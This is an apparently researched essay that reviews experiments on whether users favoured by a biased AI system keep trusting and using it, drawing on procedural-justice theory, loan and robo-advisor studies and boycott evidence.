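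This motive should be strongest when a customer commits for a long time and can't check the quality of the service, as with a pension, and weak when results are quick and obvious, as with a delivery app. This is a problem for the market claim, because the customers with most reason to worry are often the ones who find it hardest to leave. Someone with a 25-year mortgage might worry about the lender's methods but have to pay a penalty to switch. Delivery app customers can switch in two minutes, but they may see no need to before something goes wrong.

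Studies of layoffs give some evidence that people who keep their jobs still care about the process. *Interactive Effects of Procedural Justice and Outcome Negativity on Victims and Survivors* (1994), by Brockner and colleagues, covered employees who had lost their jobs, employees who knew they soon would, and employees who had kept them. In all three groups, more negative outcomes led to worse reactions only among those who thought the process was unfair. However, the employees who kept their jobs had seen colleagues go and could reasonably wonder who would be next. An app's customers don't see the people it treats badly, and they usually have no sign that it might treat them the same way.

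Some people may object simply because they think unfairness is wrong. Cropanzano and colleagues (2001) list moral virtue alongside self-interest and relationships as reasons people care about justice. Moral virtue is the most natural explanation for an objection from someone who gains, because Peter can object on moral grounds without fearing anything or feeling that he belongs. But he does have to notice the problem and care enough to give up a good return.

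### What prior trust changes

Brockner later revised the 1996 account in *Trust in Decision-Making Authorities Dictates the Form of the Interactive Relationship*, written with Bianchi and Van den Bos. The paper reports four surveys of employees in the United States, the Netherlands and Britain, followed by an experiment. The simple interaction from the 1996 review was not statistically significant in any of the four surveys. The interaction depended on how much employees already trusted management. Those with high trust reacted especially badly when both the outcome and the process were bad, consistent with the review. Those with low trust reacted especially well when both were good, and were lukewarm otherwise.

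For distrustful people, process matters more when the outcome is good. In all four surveys, distrustful employees with favourable outcomes responded significantly better if they also thought the process was fair. The researchers argue that people who expect bad treatment need more evidence than a good result to change their minds. A three-study paper by Bianchi, Brockner and Van den Bos reports the same pattern, but the two papers share several authors, so they are hardly independent.

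Many people already distrust AI companies, so this finding is more favourable to the market claim than the 1996 review, but it doesn't quite support it. A distrustful customer who gets a good outcome from an unfair process stays about as distrustful as before, so the company fails to gain his trust but doesn't lose any. A favoured customer who started out trusting the company had more trust to lose, but he should be fairly forgiving as long as his own results hold up.

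### How a fair-looking process raises acceptance

If people care about process mostly when their outcome is bad, a company can calm its most dissatisfied customers by making its process fairer, without improving their outcomes. Brockner and Wiesenfeld note that a fair process often costs much less than a favourable outcome.

John Schaubroeck and colleagues studied 173 factory employees whose pay the company had frozen for a year. Half attended workshops where they learned that managers had considered their concerns and applied the freeze impartially. Among employees who didn't attend, those who suffered greater hardship from the freeze trusted the company less. Among those who did, hardship was unrelated to trust, even though their pay stayed frozen.

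Experiments with algorithms have found similar effects, though not for every safeguard. In *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, Yurrita, Draws and colleagues (2023) asked 267 people to judge how a bank had handled a loan application from a fictional customer, Kim. The bank always rejected Kim, but the researchers varied whether it explained the decision, whether an employee checked cases in which the algorithm was unsure, whether Kim could appeal, and whether the loan was for a house or a holiday.

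| Feature | Effect on perceived fairness |
|---|---|
| Explanation of how each factor counted and what would have changed the result | People rated the information as fairer |
| Appeal with new information, or to a different human reviewer | People rated the procedure as fairer |
| Employee checks uncertain cases | No detectable effect |

The option to appeal accounted for about 14% of the variation in perceived procedural fairness that the other factors didn't explain. People who thought the procedure was fairer also tended to rate the whole decision as fairer. The size of the stakes didn't change how much the option to appeal improved perceived fairness. This seems to conflict with the idea that people care more about fairness when something important is uncertain, but the participants were judging a stranger's loan and had nothing at stake themselves.

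Appeals didn't convince people that Kim had much of a say. On a scale from −3 to 3, ratings of Kim's voice in the process were −1.84 without an appeal, −0.81 with a chance to add information, and −0.65 with a new human reviewer. In Thibaut and Walker's terms, participants thought Kim had gained some process control, but not enough.

Participants never learned Kim's sex or the bank's approval rates for different groups. The lender that approves 60 men and 42 women could therefore have shown them the same explanation and appeal form and presumably received the same ratings, and some participants might even have praised its fairness. The explanations seemed to make people think the process was more consistent, and 39 of the 267 commented that algorithms help remove human bias. The study doesn't show whether this goodwill would last if the gap in approvals were reported in the news, or whether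 it would lead anyone to stay with the bank.

Other research suggests that offering appeals or explanations may not be enough to make a decision seem fair. Yurrita and colleagues cite an experiment by Vaccaro and colleagues in which none of several ways to appeal made a decision seem fairer. They also cite work by Schoeffer and colleagues, who found that explanations improved people's view of the information but led them to question how the system used it. A woman might first discover what is wrong from an explanation such as "we deducted 12 points for a career break."

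Whether appeals reduce the disparity depends on who uses them. Suppose that all of the lender's rejected applicants have a right to appeal, one in ten does, and half of the appeals succeed. Out of every 100 applicants of each sex, the lender approves two more men and about three more women. The ratio of women's approval rate to men's rises only from 0.70 to 0.72, still well below four-fifths.

Appeals could do more if people could combine them. Yurrita and co-researchers interviewed 21 people with experience of renting out their homes. The participants wanted help understanding and contesting decisions, and the researchers recommend supporting collective as well as individual action. Fifty women who compared their rejection letters could spot a pattern that none of them would see alone. The lender could also find it by sorting its appeals by sex, but it has less reason to look if the appeals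 process has already stopped most people from complaining.

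## Whether biased AI loses the trust of the users it favours

Equity theory and most procedural justice research predict that people who benefit from a biased system will lose less trust in it than people it disadvantages. Several experiments since 2019 bear on this prediction for AI, and their results conflict. People who only read that a system favours their group often trust it about as little as everyone else does. But people who get a good result from a system think better of it, and in one experiment the good result affected opinions of the system more than learning that it was biased.

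### The robo-advisor experiment

The main evidence that favoured users lose trust comes from the robo-advisor experiment that Draws and colleagues ran in June 2019, more than three years before the release of ChatGPT. Most participants came from a website that pays people to do short tasks, and earned 10 cents each. After exclusions, 489 people remained, 238 men and 251 women, with an average age of 42.

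Participants imagined that their bank's app offered an "AI advisor" that would monitor their finances and suggest savings strategies or investments. They read that account balances grew by an average of 20% a year for customers who used it and 10% for customers who didn't. They then said how much they trusted the advisor, whether they would use it and whether they thought they would personally benefit. On the next page they saw separate figures for men and women, in one of four versions chosen at random, and answered the same questions again.

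The table shows the yearly growth for men and women who used the advisor, and how many participants changed their minds about using it.

| Version | Men's growth | Women's growth | Switched from yes to no | Switched from no to yes | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 20% | 20% | 1 | 2 | 124 |
| Little bias | 25% | 15% | 9 | 1 | 121 |
| Strong bias | 30% | 10% | 23 | 1 | 121 |
| Extreme bias | 35% | 5% | 16 | 1 | 122 |

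The average annual return for all users was 20% in every version, and people who didn't use the advisor always got 10%. In the extreme version, a woman with $10,000 in her account would gain $500 in a year with the advisor and $1,000 without it, while a man with the same balance would gain $3,500 with it.

The change in trust differed between the versions (p < 0.001), and trust tended to fall further as the bias grew. Women also expected less personal benefit the more biased the version was, while men's expectations didn't change. Draws and colleagues found no clear difference between the amounts of trust men and women lost, though they had predicted one. They concluded that the men had lost as much trust as the women even though the men could see that the advisor would still benefit them.

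The men's steady answers about personal benefit are a little strange. In the extreme version, the first page led men to expect a 20% return, but the table then showed that the advisor earned men 35%. If they believed the table, they should have expected to benefit more. Perhaps the higher return and the loss of trust cancelled out. The men may also have thought that an average for all men was a poor guide to their own savings.

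For a company, answers about use matter more than answers about trust. Of the 364 people who saw a biased version, 48 (13%) switched from yes to no, and only three switched the other way. Chance is very unlikely to explain this, since almost nobody in the control group switched. But the effect didn't grow steadily as the bias increased, and 313 of the 364 gave the same answer both times, though for some that answer was no. These are also only survey answers, and experiments with repeated loans are a better test of what people do.

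The paper doesn't split these counts by sex, which is a bigger problem for the market claim. Half of the 48 could be men, or nearly all could be women who saw that the advisor did little for them, so the experiment doesn't show that favoured customers became less willing to use the product.

### How equal the fall in trust was

In direct comparisons between each pair of versions, only the extreme version differed significantly from the control. A gap of 30% earnings for men and 10% for women produced no clear loss of trust in this experiment, although a real robo-advisor with that gap would probably cause a scandal. There may have been a smaller loss that the experiment couldn't detect.

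The claim that men and women lost the same amount of trust depends on a separate test of whether the effect of bias differed by sex, which gave p = 0.096. If bias affected men and women identically, a difference at least this large would occur by chance about one time in ten. The test therefore shows neither that the sexes reacted differently nor that they reacted the same.

Draws and colleagues measured the evidence for an equal fall in trust using Bayes factors, which compare how well two explanations predict the data. The explanation that bias affects both sexes equally predicted the data about 3.6 times better than the explanation that its effect depends on sex. By the usual convention, this is moderate evidence. Someone who first thought the two explanations equally likely would now give the equal effect a probability of about 78%.

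In the same calculation, the best explanation also included a difference between men and women that was the same in all four versions, and it did about 13 times better than an explanation without one. So one sex's trust probably changed more than the other's overall, which the paper doesn't discuss. It is hard to see why this gap should be as large in the control version, where the advisor treated everyone alike, as in the biased versions. It is therefore safer to describe the two falls in trust as similar than as the same.

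A larger experiment could settle this. The 238 men were split across four versions, with only about 60 in each, and the paper reports no separate test for men. Comparing men's loss of trust with women's is also harder than measuring either loss alone, because the uncertainty in both adds up. A study typically needs about four times as many people to measure a difference between two effects as precisely as one overall effect.

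Even if the men did lose trust, they may not have objected to the unfairness. They were asked whether the advisor could "in general" be trusted to make correct recommendations. Before seeing the split, a man had reason to think the advisor helped its users. In the extreme version, he learned that it left half of them worse off than they would have been without it. He could reasonably conclude that its recommendations were often wrong, even if he didn't care about women's savings.

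This factual explanation fits the results fairly well, because trust clearly fell only in the version where women would have done better without the advisor. If men objected mainly to unfairness, their trust should already have fallen when they earned three times as much as women. People also seem to feel less outrage when an algorithm discriminates than when a person does, which makes a purely moral reaction less likely. But the experiment can't rule out a purely moral reaction, and some men may have had both reasons.

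How a company can win back a favoured user depends on why he lost trust. Suppose Peter, who earned more from his app than Maria did, stops trusting it. If he objects to the unfairness, the company has to improve Maria's returns. If he only doubts the advice, the company can show him that its recommendations work well for men like him, without reducing the disparity.

Draws and colleagues add that the men may have thought of women they care about or felt loyal to women as a group. Their study tested only a bias in favour of men, so women might react differently to an advisor that favoured them.

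A later pair of experiments on loans weakly supports this result. In *How Gender and Type of Algorithmic Group Discrimination Influence Ratings*, Utz (2024) expected women to rate an algorithm that favoured men as less fair than men did, with no such difference for an unbiased algorithm. In both experiments, the difference between the sexes appeared with the unbiased algorithm instead. But in the first experiment, only 47% of the people who saw the version favouring men recognised that it did. Many of the men probably hadn't noticed their advantage, so their ratings are weak evidence that they rejected it.

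### Which favoured people object

An experiment on race found that some people trust a system less when it favours them than when it disadvantages them. Kim, Lee and Oh (2024), in *Questioning Artificial Intelligence*, asked 604 people in the United States to think of a friend of a different race who matched them in gender, age, education and economic status. Participants then read nine situations in which they and the friend used the same automated system and one of them got a worse result, such as a higher interest rate or recommendations for lower-paid jobs. Half the participants read only situations in which they did worse, and the other half read only situations in which the friend did worse.

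These are the average ratings of trust, from 1 to 7:

| | System disadvantages the participant | System disadvantages the friend |
|---|---|---|
| White participants | 2.84 | 2.57 |
| Participants of colour | 2.49 | 2.89 |

White participants trusted the system less when it favoured them over a friend of colour. The gap of 0.28 is modest, but it goes against their self-interest. Participants of colour instead trusted the system more when it favoured them. About 58% of participants of colour had thought of a White friend, but those who thought of a friend from another minority also trusted the system more when it favoured them.

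The most likely reason for the contrast is that people recognised only some of the bad results as discrimination. The scenarios didn't give race as the reason for the worse result, so participants had to infer it. White participants thought a system was more likely to disadvantage the friend in everyday life (4.32 out of 7) than to disadvantage themselves (3.50). They also found the friend's bad result more questionable than their own. They may have blamed their own on a glitch, or assumed that the system had a good reason for it.

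If so, the result is weaker evidence about giving up an advantage than it first seems. White participants may have trusted the system more when they lost simply because they didn't think it was discriminating. Kim and colleagues also didn't test a version in which both friends got the same result, so their experiment can't show how much trust a biased system loses compared with a fair one. All four averages are well below the midpoint of 4, but people might have rated an unbiased system low too.

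The friend probably also made a difference, since app users like Peter and Maria are strangers. But trust was lowest in the three situations about insurance premiums, salaries and interest rates, where somebody clearly lost money. People may therefore object more strongly to bias in finance than in, for example, voice recognition.

Work from 2025 adds that people's reactions depend on what they know about the history of a bias. Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2025), in *Lay Perceptions of Algorithmic Discrimination in the Context of Systemic Injustice*, told 716 Americans about a company whose hiring algorithm gave Black applicants lower scores than White applicants with similar qualifications. Half of the participants had first read two paragraphs about racial discrimination in hiring. Their average trust in the algorithm, on a scale from −3 to 3, works out as follows:

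| | No background | Read about discrimination in hiring |
|---|---|---|
| White participants | −1.27 | −1.55 |
| Other participants | −1.48 | −1.29 |

White participants who had not read the background on discrimination trusted the algorithm about as little as everyone else, although it favoured White applicants. Draws and colleagues found something similar. After reading about discrimination, White participants became more negative and the others became slightly more positive. Lima and colleagues suggest that reminders of past human bias can make algorithms look objective by comparison, even to people from groups that have suffered discrimination.

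The difference between the two reactions is statistically significant, but the changes within each group are less certain. The rise among minority participants could easily be due to chance. White participants' fall in trust has a p-value of about 0.08, calculated from the published standard errors, which just misses the usual threshold for significance. The evidence that they saw the scoring process as less fair is stronger.

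The same researchers also compared different kinds of bias. In *Laypeople's Attitudes Towards Fair, Affirmative, and Discriminatory Decision-Making Algorithms* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, 2025), 1,193 Americans read about an algorithm that helped with either hiring or bail decisions. Some read that it treated everyone equally. Others read that it prioritised either historically privileged groups (which the researchers call discriminatory) or historically marginalised groups (which they call affirmative). A control group read nothing about whom it favoured.

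Participants trusted the equal algorithm more than the discriminatory or affirmative one. White and non-White participants rated the discriminatory algorithm similarly, so there was no sign that White participants judged it more leniently. In the bail study, White participants were about as negative about the affirmative algorithm as about the discriminatory one. Most of them could presumably guess that the discriminatory algorithm would favour people like them and the affirmative one wouldn't, so this suggests a general dislike of unequal treatment.

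Participants' opinions of the discriminatory algorithm depended more on their politics than on their race. More liberal participants judged it more negatively in both hiring and bail decisions. A company might therefore lose less trust among the customers its algorithm favours if most of them are conservative.

However, the algorithm in this study openly prioritised one group over another, which is much closer to disparate treatment than to disparate impact. People may judge an unintended gap in returns less harshly. Lima and colleagues also didn't name the groups. When asked who was marginalised, about 82% of participants mentioned racial minorities, but some may have been thinking of poor people or women. A White participant with little money might therefore not have felt favoured.

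### Getting a good result

The people in these experiments received nothing from the systems they judged, but Wang, Harper and Zhu (2020), in *Factors Influencing Perceived Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, gave participants what looked like a real result. They studied 579 workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a site for small online jobs, after excluding 11 who failed an attention check. The workers read that the site was trying out an algorithm to award its "Masters" qualification, which gives access to better-paid tasks, and saw a table of the algorithm's error rates. They then submitted their worker IDs and were told whether they had passed.

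In the biased version, the algorithm made errors for 2.6% of men and 10.7% of women, and for 0.7% of White workers and 6.4% of Asian workers. In the unbiased version, the error rate was a little over 6% for every group. The researchers had actually chosen at random who passed, and they told the workers this afterwards.

Failing lowered workers' ratings of the algorithm's fairness by 1.03 points on a seven-point scale, and bias lowered them by 0.40. For a worker who had expected to pass, the researchers' model predicts these ratings:

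| | Unbiased algorithm | Biased algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Passed | 4.93 | 4.54 |
| Failed | 3.90 | 3.50 |

Learning of the bias lowered workers' fairness ratings, but passing raised them by more, so a worker who passed under a biased algorithm would rate it as fairer than a worker who failed would rate an unbiased one. The model applies the same reduction for bias whether people pass or fail, so these figures don't show whether passing made workers more forgiving of it.

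Someone can also pass without belonging to the favoured group. A woman could pass under the algorithm that made four times as many errors for women, and she might feel both lucky and wronged. Peter, by contrast, got his good result because of the bias.

The penalty for bias also depended on who had built the algorithm. When the algorithm used hand-written rules, with no published details and no human review, bias lowered ratings by 1.07 points if an outside company had built it, but by only about 0.10 if the organisation's own computer scientists had. Publishing more about how the algorithm worked made the penalty larger, so a company that wants to keep the trust of its favoured customers might conclude that it should disclose less.

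Wang and colleagues measured perceived fairness, and newer studies have found that a good result also raises trust. Esch, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *AI Resource Allocation*, had 929 people in Germany state their preferences in four imagined situations, such as the allocation of garden plots or kindergarten places. Each person got what they wanted in two of them, chosen at random. A good result raised trust in the AI by 0.65 points on a five-point scale. It also raised the perceived fairness of the procedure by 0.83, although the result was random. Explaining how the system worked made no difference to trust, whether the result was good or bad.

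Participants in that study knew that the decisions wouldn't affect them. *AI-Based Decision Making* (Esch, Fares and colleagues, 2026) looked at real allocations of presentation and project topics to 329 students in 39 university courses. Some lecturers said that an AI would assign the topics and others said that they would do it themselves, but the same simple algorithm assigned them in every course. Students' trust didn't depend on who they thought had decided, or on whether they had heard that the process was fair, but it rose strongly with how favourable they found their own topic.

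This last finding is only a correlation. Esch and colleagues asked students to rate their topic after the allocation, so students who already trusted the process may have been happier with what they got. The experiment with imagined situations avoids this problem because good results were assigned at random. But participants in both studies were never told that the system was biased against any group, so it is unclear how much of the extra trust would remain if they knew.

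### Why the results differ

The studies put people in quite different positions:

| Study | What participants knew about bias | Personal result | Did those who gained think better of the system? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draws and colleagues | Average growth for men and women | None | No clear difference |
| Kim and colleagues | A friend of another race did better or worse | Imagined | Participants of colour did, White participants did the opposite |
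| Lima and colleagues, hiring | Black applicants got lower scores | None | No |
| Lima and colleagues, hiring and bail | Unnamed privileged groups came first | None | No difference by race |
| Wang and colleagues | Error rates for each group | Seemed real | Yes |
| Esch and colleagues, imagined allocations | Nothing | Imagined | Yes |
| Esch and colleagues, course topics | Nothing | Real | Yes |

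Much of the disagreement probably comes from the difference between reading about a bias and getting a result. A man who reads that an advisor earns men 35% has no money at stake, so he can condemn it without losing anything. A worker who has just gained access to better-paid tasks has a reason to believe the test was fair, because otherwise they might not have deserved to qualify.

Group statistics and personal results also give people different information. A table of returns for men and women shows how the advisor treats its users in general, which is what Draws and colleagues asked about. People learn from a personal result how the system has treated them, and they seem to generalise from it. Customers regularly get personal results but rarely see group statistics, so the studies of outcomes are closer to ordinary life in this respect.

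The long history of discrimination by sex and race may be why people object to such bias even when they gain from it. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the women in Utz's first experiment thought an algorithm that favoured married people was even less fair than one that favoured men. Draws and colleagues suggest an experiment that assigns the advantage at random. If the participants who got it still lost trust, loyalty to women couldn't be the reason.

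Whether a study measured fairness or trust probably explains less. In the hiring study by Lima and colleagues, people's trust in the algorithm correlated strongly with how fair they thought its scores were (0.83, where 1 is a perfect correlation). Esch and colleagues found that a good result raised both trust and perceived fairness.

The order in which people learn things may matter more, as it did in Van den Bos and colleagues' studies of Dutch students. Wang and colleagues showed workers the error rates first, so the bias could easily have shaped their opinions, but the result still mattered more than the bias. By the time Peter hears about the bias, he may have years of evidence that the app works for him.

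None of these experiments gave people a real gain because of their sex or race, told them so and then measured their trust. The workers who passed under the biased algorithm are the closest match to an investor like Peter. If he reacts as they did, learning of the bias will lower his opinion of the app somewhat, but he will still think better of it than of a fair app that had served him badly.

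## Whether users who distrust a biased system stop using it

Distrust reduces a company's revenue only if the people who distrust its product use it less. In surveys, some people say they would stop using a biased system. But in experiments where staying or leaving affected people's pay, their decisions depended mainly on how often the system approved them. The gap in approval rates between groups had little or no effect of its own.

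### What people say they would do

In the robo-advisor experiment, 48 of the 364 people who saw a biased version changed their answer about using the advisor from yes to no. Draws and colleagues didn't report how many of the 48 were men. Women had a much better reason to change, because in the two most biased versions they could earn at least as much without the advisor, while a man who left would give up at least two-thirds of his return. All 39 people who changed to no in those versions could therefore have been women acting in their own financial interest.

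Participants also lost nothing by saying no. They answered the same question before and after seeing a table that highlighted a gap between men and women, so some may have guessed what the researchers were looking for.

A survey of students is more encouraging for the market claim. Starke and colleagues describe this 2020 study, in which Frank Marcinkowski and others asked about universities that use algorithms to choose applicants. Students who found the procedure less fair were more inclined to leave a university that used it. Their view of whether the results were fair had no detectable effect on this inclination, though it did affect the university's reputation. Students were also more willing to protest if they thought either the procedure or the results were unfair.

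This goes against the idea that people leave a system only when they get bad results from it themselves. These students presumably already had a university place, so they had little to lose from an unfair admissions system. If customers think the same way, a man could leave a biased lender over its methods even though it gave him a good loan.

However, the students only reported an intention to leave, which is much easier than leaving, since changing university can mean moving to another city and repeating courses. Students may also identify with their university more than customers identify with a bank, which would make them care more about its procedures. And because this was a survey, students who were already unhappy may have both judged the procedure more harshly and been more willing to leave.

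### When leaving affects people's pay

Gemalmaz and Yin (2022), in *Understanding Decision Subjects' Fairness Perceptions and Retention in Repeated Interactions*, tested what people do when money is at stake. They recruited American workers on Mechanical Turk to play small-business owners who needed loans from a bank. Each player started with 600 coins and a randomly assigned credit score and group, either red or blue.

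Applying for a loan cost 50 coins, and an approval paid 100. Everyone had to apply once. After that, they could apply up to nine more times, or leave for good and keep their coins. The researchers exchanged coins for real money at 500 coins to $1.50. Applying therefore gained coins on average only if the chance of approval was above 50%.

The players knew that the bank used an AI model. Half the players, roughly, dealt with a fair model and the rest with one that favoured the red group. These were their chances:

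| Player | Chance of approval | Average gain per application |
|---|---|---|
| High score, favoured group | 90% | 40 coins |
| High score, fair bank | 70% | 20 coins |
| High score, disfavoured group | 50% | 0 coins |
| Low score, favoured group | 40% | −10 coins |
| Low score, fair bank | 30% | −20 coins |
| Low score, disfavoured group | 20% | −30 coins |

After every round in which they applied, players also saw how the bank had treated at least 1,000 simulated applicants, with separate charts for red and blue applicants. Real borrowers almost never get this information, so players who cared about fairness had an unusually good chance to act on it.

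Among 809 players, those at the biased bank applied for 0.12 fewer rounds on average than those at the fair one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The average difference was small because favoured and disfavoured players reacted in opposite ways. Compared with players at the fair bank, favoured players stayed 0.58 rounds longer (p = 0.075) and disfavoured players left 0.69 rounds earlier (p = 0.023).

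The groups in the game were about equal in size, so the extra applications from favoured players nearly offset those lost from disadvantaged players. A lender with more favoured than disadvantaged customers might gain business. If 800 favoured customers each made 0.58 more applications and 200 disadvantaged ones each made 0.69 fewer, the lender would gain 464 applications and lose 138. The evidence that favoured players stayed longer is weak, but nothing in this experiment suggests that they left.

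Players' opinions and behaviour didn't always match. Players rated the bank's fairness on a scale from 6 to 30. According to the researchers' model, favoured players with the lowest credit scores rated the biased bank about 2 points higher than similar players rated the fair bank. Favoured players with the highest scores rated it about 0.9 points lower, perhaps because they thought they deserved their loans anyway. Yet the model predicts that both groups would stay at least half a round longer. These estimates are rough, but they suggest that some customers use a biased system more even though they find it less fair, which weakens the claim that distrust will make the market correct unfair algorithms.

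Gemalmaz and Yin also asked players, after the game, how far they agreed with four statements about fairness. One statement was that they would stop using an unfair AI system even if it tended to favour them. Players who expressed more concern about fairness left earlier. Someone who answered "agree" throughout left about one round before someone who answered "disagree", after allowing for one statement with the opposite meaning. But concerned players also left the fair bank earlier, and the researchers found no sign that bias affected them more than it affected others. People who had just quit may also have been more likely to say they cared about fairness.

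### Poor odds or unfair odds

Disfavoured players might have left the biased bank because it rejected them often or because it treated the other group better. To separate these reasons, Gemalmaz and Yin ran a second experiment with 636 new players, all in the red group. Every player had the same chances of approval as at the fair bank, 70% with a high score and 30% with a low one. Only the blue group's chances varied, and they could be the same as the red group's, worse or better.

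Players stayed for almost the same number of rounds in all three versions. In the combined data from both experiments, players with a higher chance of approval clearly stayed longer, by about 0.75 rounds for every 20 percentage points. After accounting for this, players in the favoured group stayed 0.04 rounds longer and those in the disfavoured group 0.01 rounds less. The margin of error is about half a round either way, so unfairness could still have a small effect.

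If this result holds for real products, customers leave a biased system because it serves them badly, not because it is biased. Maria closes her investment account because it earns her too little, and she would do the same if Peter's account earned too little as well. Peter's account earns enough, so he has no such reason to leave.

Surprisingly, the players rated the bank as fairest when it approved the blue group more often than their own. Some explained that most applicants with high scores were getting loans, or that people with low scores still had a chance. They seem to have judged the bank partly by how generous it was overall, and it was most generous in the version that put them at a disadvantage.

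The results of this game may not generalise far. Red and blue have no history of discrimination behind them. The stakes were small (an average gain of 20 coins was worth 6 cents), and the players were Mechanical Turk workers, who are there to earn money. Leaving also ended the game, because there was no other bank to go to.

### Real gender and a chance to improve

*Understanding Decision Subjects' Engagement with and Perceived Fairness of AI Models* (Gemalmaz and Yin, 2024), a follow-up, addressed some of these concerns. It used a similar loan game but let players pay 5 coins to try to raise their credit score before applying. In the first experiment, these attempts were equally likely to succeed at every score. In the second, raising a low score was easier than raising a high one for some players and harder for others. The third experiment replaced red and blue with the players' own gender,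 and the biased bank favoured men by 20 percentage points over women with the same score.

The table shows how players at the biased bank differed from players at the fair one in both papers. An asterisk marks a difference that is unlikely to be due to chance.

| Experiment | Players | Rounds, favoured | Rounds, disfavoured | Fairness rating, favoured | Fairness rating, disfavoured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
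| 2022, fixed credit scores | 809 | +0.58 | −0.69* | +0.57 | −0.68* |
| 2024, all scores equally hard to raise | 368 | +0.77 | +0.08 | +0.27 | −1.41* |
| 2024, low scores easier to raise | 328 | +0.18 | −0.79 | −0.06 | −0.63 |
| 2024, low scores harder to raise | 385 | −0.18 | +0.12 | −0.58 | −2.14* |
| 2024, groups by gender | 416 | +0.64 | +0.18 | +0.23 | −1.38* |

In the follow-up, disfavoured players usually rated the biased bank less fair, but they didn't clearly leave it earlier. Favoured players stayed longer in four of the five comparisons, though chance could explain each difference.

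The gender experiment is the most relevant to real discrimination. Women thought their pay depended on a bank that favoured men, although the researchers gave everyone the same $3.30 bonus. The women rated the bank as less fair but kept applying. Men neither left earlier nor rated the bank as less fair, which conflicts with the loss of trust that Draws and colleagues found among men in the robo-advisor study. Those men only read about the bias, while the men in the loan game believed they were earning money from it, so this may be another case where getting a good result matters more than knowing about the bias.

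The samples are too small to rule out a change in women's behaviour. The likely range for the effect is from 0.8 rounds fewer to 1.1 rounds more. If the true effect were a drop of 0.8 rounds, a bank would lose a noticeable amount of business from women.

Disfavoured players may have stayed because they could improve their odds of approval. In the first experiment, an attempt to raise a credit score succeeded 44% of the time, so moving up one level cost about 11 coins on average. Each level raised the chance of approval by 7 percentage points, worth 7 coins per application, so a player who applied twice more would recover the cost. Gemalmaz and Yin suggest that this led players to think about what they could still earn instead of how the bank treated their group. They also speculate that the women were used to working around bias.

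Gemalmaz and Yin suggest that a company with an unfair system might keep its disadvantaged users by advising them on how to qualify. They present this as a temporary measure while the company fixes the system, and warn against treating it as a substitute for the fix. But a company could give the same advice to avoid fixing the system, which should worry anyone who relies on users leaving to correct bias.

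They also warn that competition could change their results, since people might care more about fairness when several banks offer loans. None of their experiments tested this.

### How much unease it would take to leave

The Fehr-Schmidt formula gives a rough idea of what a rival would change. Its β is how much satisfaction a person loses for each unit by which they are ahead of someone else. In the strong version of the robo-advisor, one unit can be a percentage point of return.

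A man who keeps the advisor earns 30, while women who use it earn 10. His satisfaction is therefore 30 − 20β. If he stops, he earns 10 like the women, and has no lead left to feel uneasy about. He prefers to stop only if

10 > 30 − 20β, which means β > 1.

Fehr and Schmidt ruled out values that high as implausible. With the average β of 0.331 from Nunnari and Pozzi's meta-analysis, keeping the advisor is worth about 23.4 to him, compared with 10 for stopping.

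A larger gap doesn't make the man more likely to stop using the advisor. In the extreme version, he gets 35 − 30β if he stays. If he stops, he earns 10, still 5 more than the women who kept the advisor, so he gets 10 − 5β. Stopping is again better for him only if β > 1, because each point of return he gives up closes the gap by only one point, whatever its size.

Distrust wouldn't necessarily make him leave either. Suppose news of the bias makes him doubt that he will earn 30 with the advisor. He still does better to keep it as long as he expects to earn more than the 10 he could earn without it, so he can lose a great deal of trust in its advice before he has reason to leave.

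The result changes if a fair rival pays 20 to men and women alike, but it depends on whom he compares himself with after he switches:

| What he does | Women he compares himself with | His satisfaction | He prefers this to staying if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stops using any advisor | Old advisor's customers, who earn 10 | 10 | β > 1 |
| Switches to the fair rival | Rival's customers, who earn 20 | 20 | β > 0.5 |
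| Switches to the fair rival | Old advisor's customers, who earn 10 | 20 − 10β | β > 1 |

If he now compares himself with the rival's women, he has escaped the inequity, and a β above 0.5 makes that worth giving up 10 points of return. If he still thinks about the women he left behind, he has given up 10 points without making them any better off. People who care most about the victims may therefore have less reason to switch than people who just want to stop feeling like beneficiaries.

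A man with the average β wouldn't switch in either case, but the company's loss depends on how many men have a β above 0.5. When Fehr and Schmidt chose values to fit earlier experiments, they gave 40% of people a β of 0.6. The company would suffer a serious loss if those people compared themselves with the rival's customers, because all of them would switch.

The rival could also attract an average man by paying a bit more. If he compares himself with the women who use the rival, it needs to pay everyone about 23.4, so his unease lets it pay 6.6 points less than the old advisor's 30. He would also prefer the fair rival at 20 if he trusted the old advisor slightly less and expected it to earn him less than about 25 instead of 30. Mild distrust and mild unease can together make him switch when neither would alone, provided that a fair alternative exists and that he stops thinking about the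 women who use the old advisor.

This calculation simplifies real life by assuming that men and women invest equal amounts, that nobody thinks men deserve more, and that the man feels no worse about the fifteenth point of his lead than about the first. It also assumes that he knows everyone's returns and pays nothing to switch. If he had to pay to switch, he would be more likely to stay. He might also feel no unease if he thought men deserved more.

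The formula also doesn't account for people who act on principle. Some men might refuse to use an advisor they consider sexist no matter how much they would gain from it, as a vegetarian refuses meat however good it tastes. Evidence from shops gives some idea of how common such refusals are.

### What shoppers do about their principles

People often don't act on their stated values when they shop. *The Elusive Green Consumer* (White, Hardisty and Habib, 2019) cites a survey in which 65% of people said they wanted to buy from brands that promote sustainability, but only about 26% did so.

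Some customers act on their principles, at least when doing so costs little. In an experiment in an American supermarket chain, Hainmueller, Hiscox and Sequeira (2015) put a Fair Trade label on two popular coffees, and sales were almost 10% higher than with a meaningless label. Sales of the more expensive coffee held steady when its price rose by 8%, but sales of the cheaper one fell by 30% when its price rose by 9%. By comparison, the man in the example above would have to give up a third of his return to switch to the fair rival.

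Boycotts are a closer comparison, because people are leaving a product they already use. In 2003 some American commentators called for a boycott of French wine because France opposed the invasion of Iraq. Chavis and Leslie (2009), in *Consumer Boycotts*, estimated that weekly sales fell by 26% at the peak and by 13% on average over the six months the boycott lasted. Other economists who studied the same episode found no effect. Even the drop that Chavis and Leslie found was for a product with excellent substitutes, such as Californian wine.

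A call for a boycott can also increase a company's sales. In 2020 the head of Goya, an American company that sells Latin American food, praised President Trump, and many people on social media promised to stop buying its products. *Spilling the Beans on Political Consumerism* (Liaukonytė, Tuchman and Zhu, 2023) found that sales rose by 22% as supporters bought more, but the increase disappeared within three weeks. The paper found little sign that Goya's core Latino customers had stopped buying. A company accused of bias might get similar support from customers who think the accusation is political, though probably not for long.

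### The campaign to quit ChatGPT

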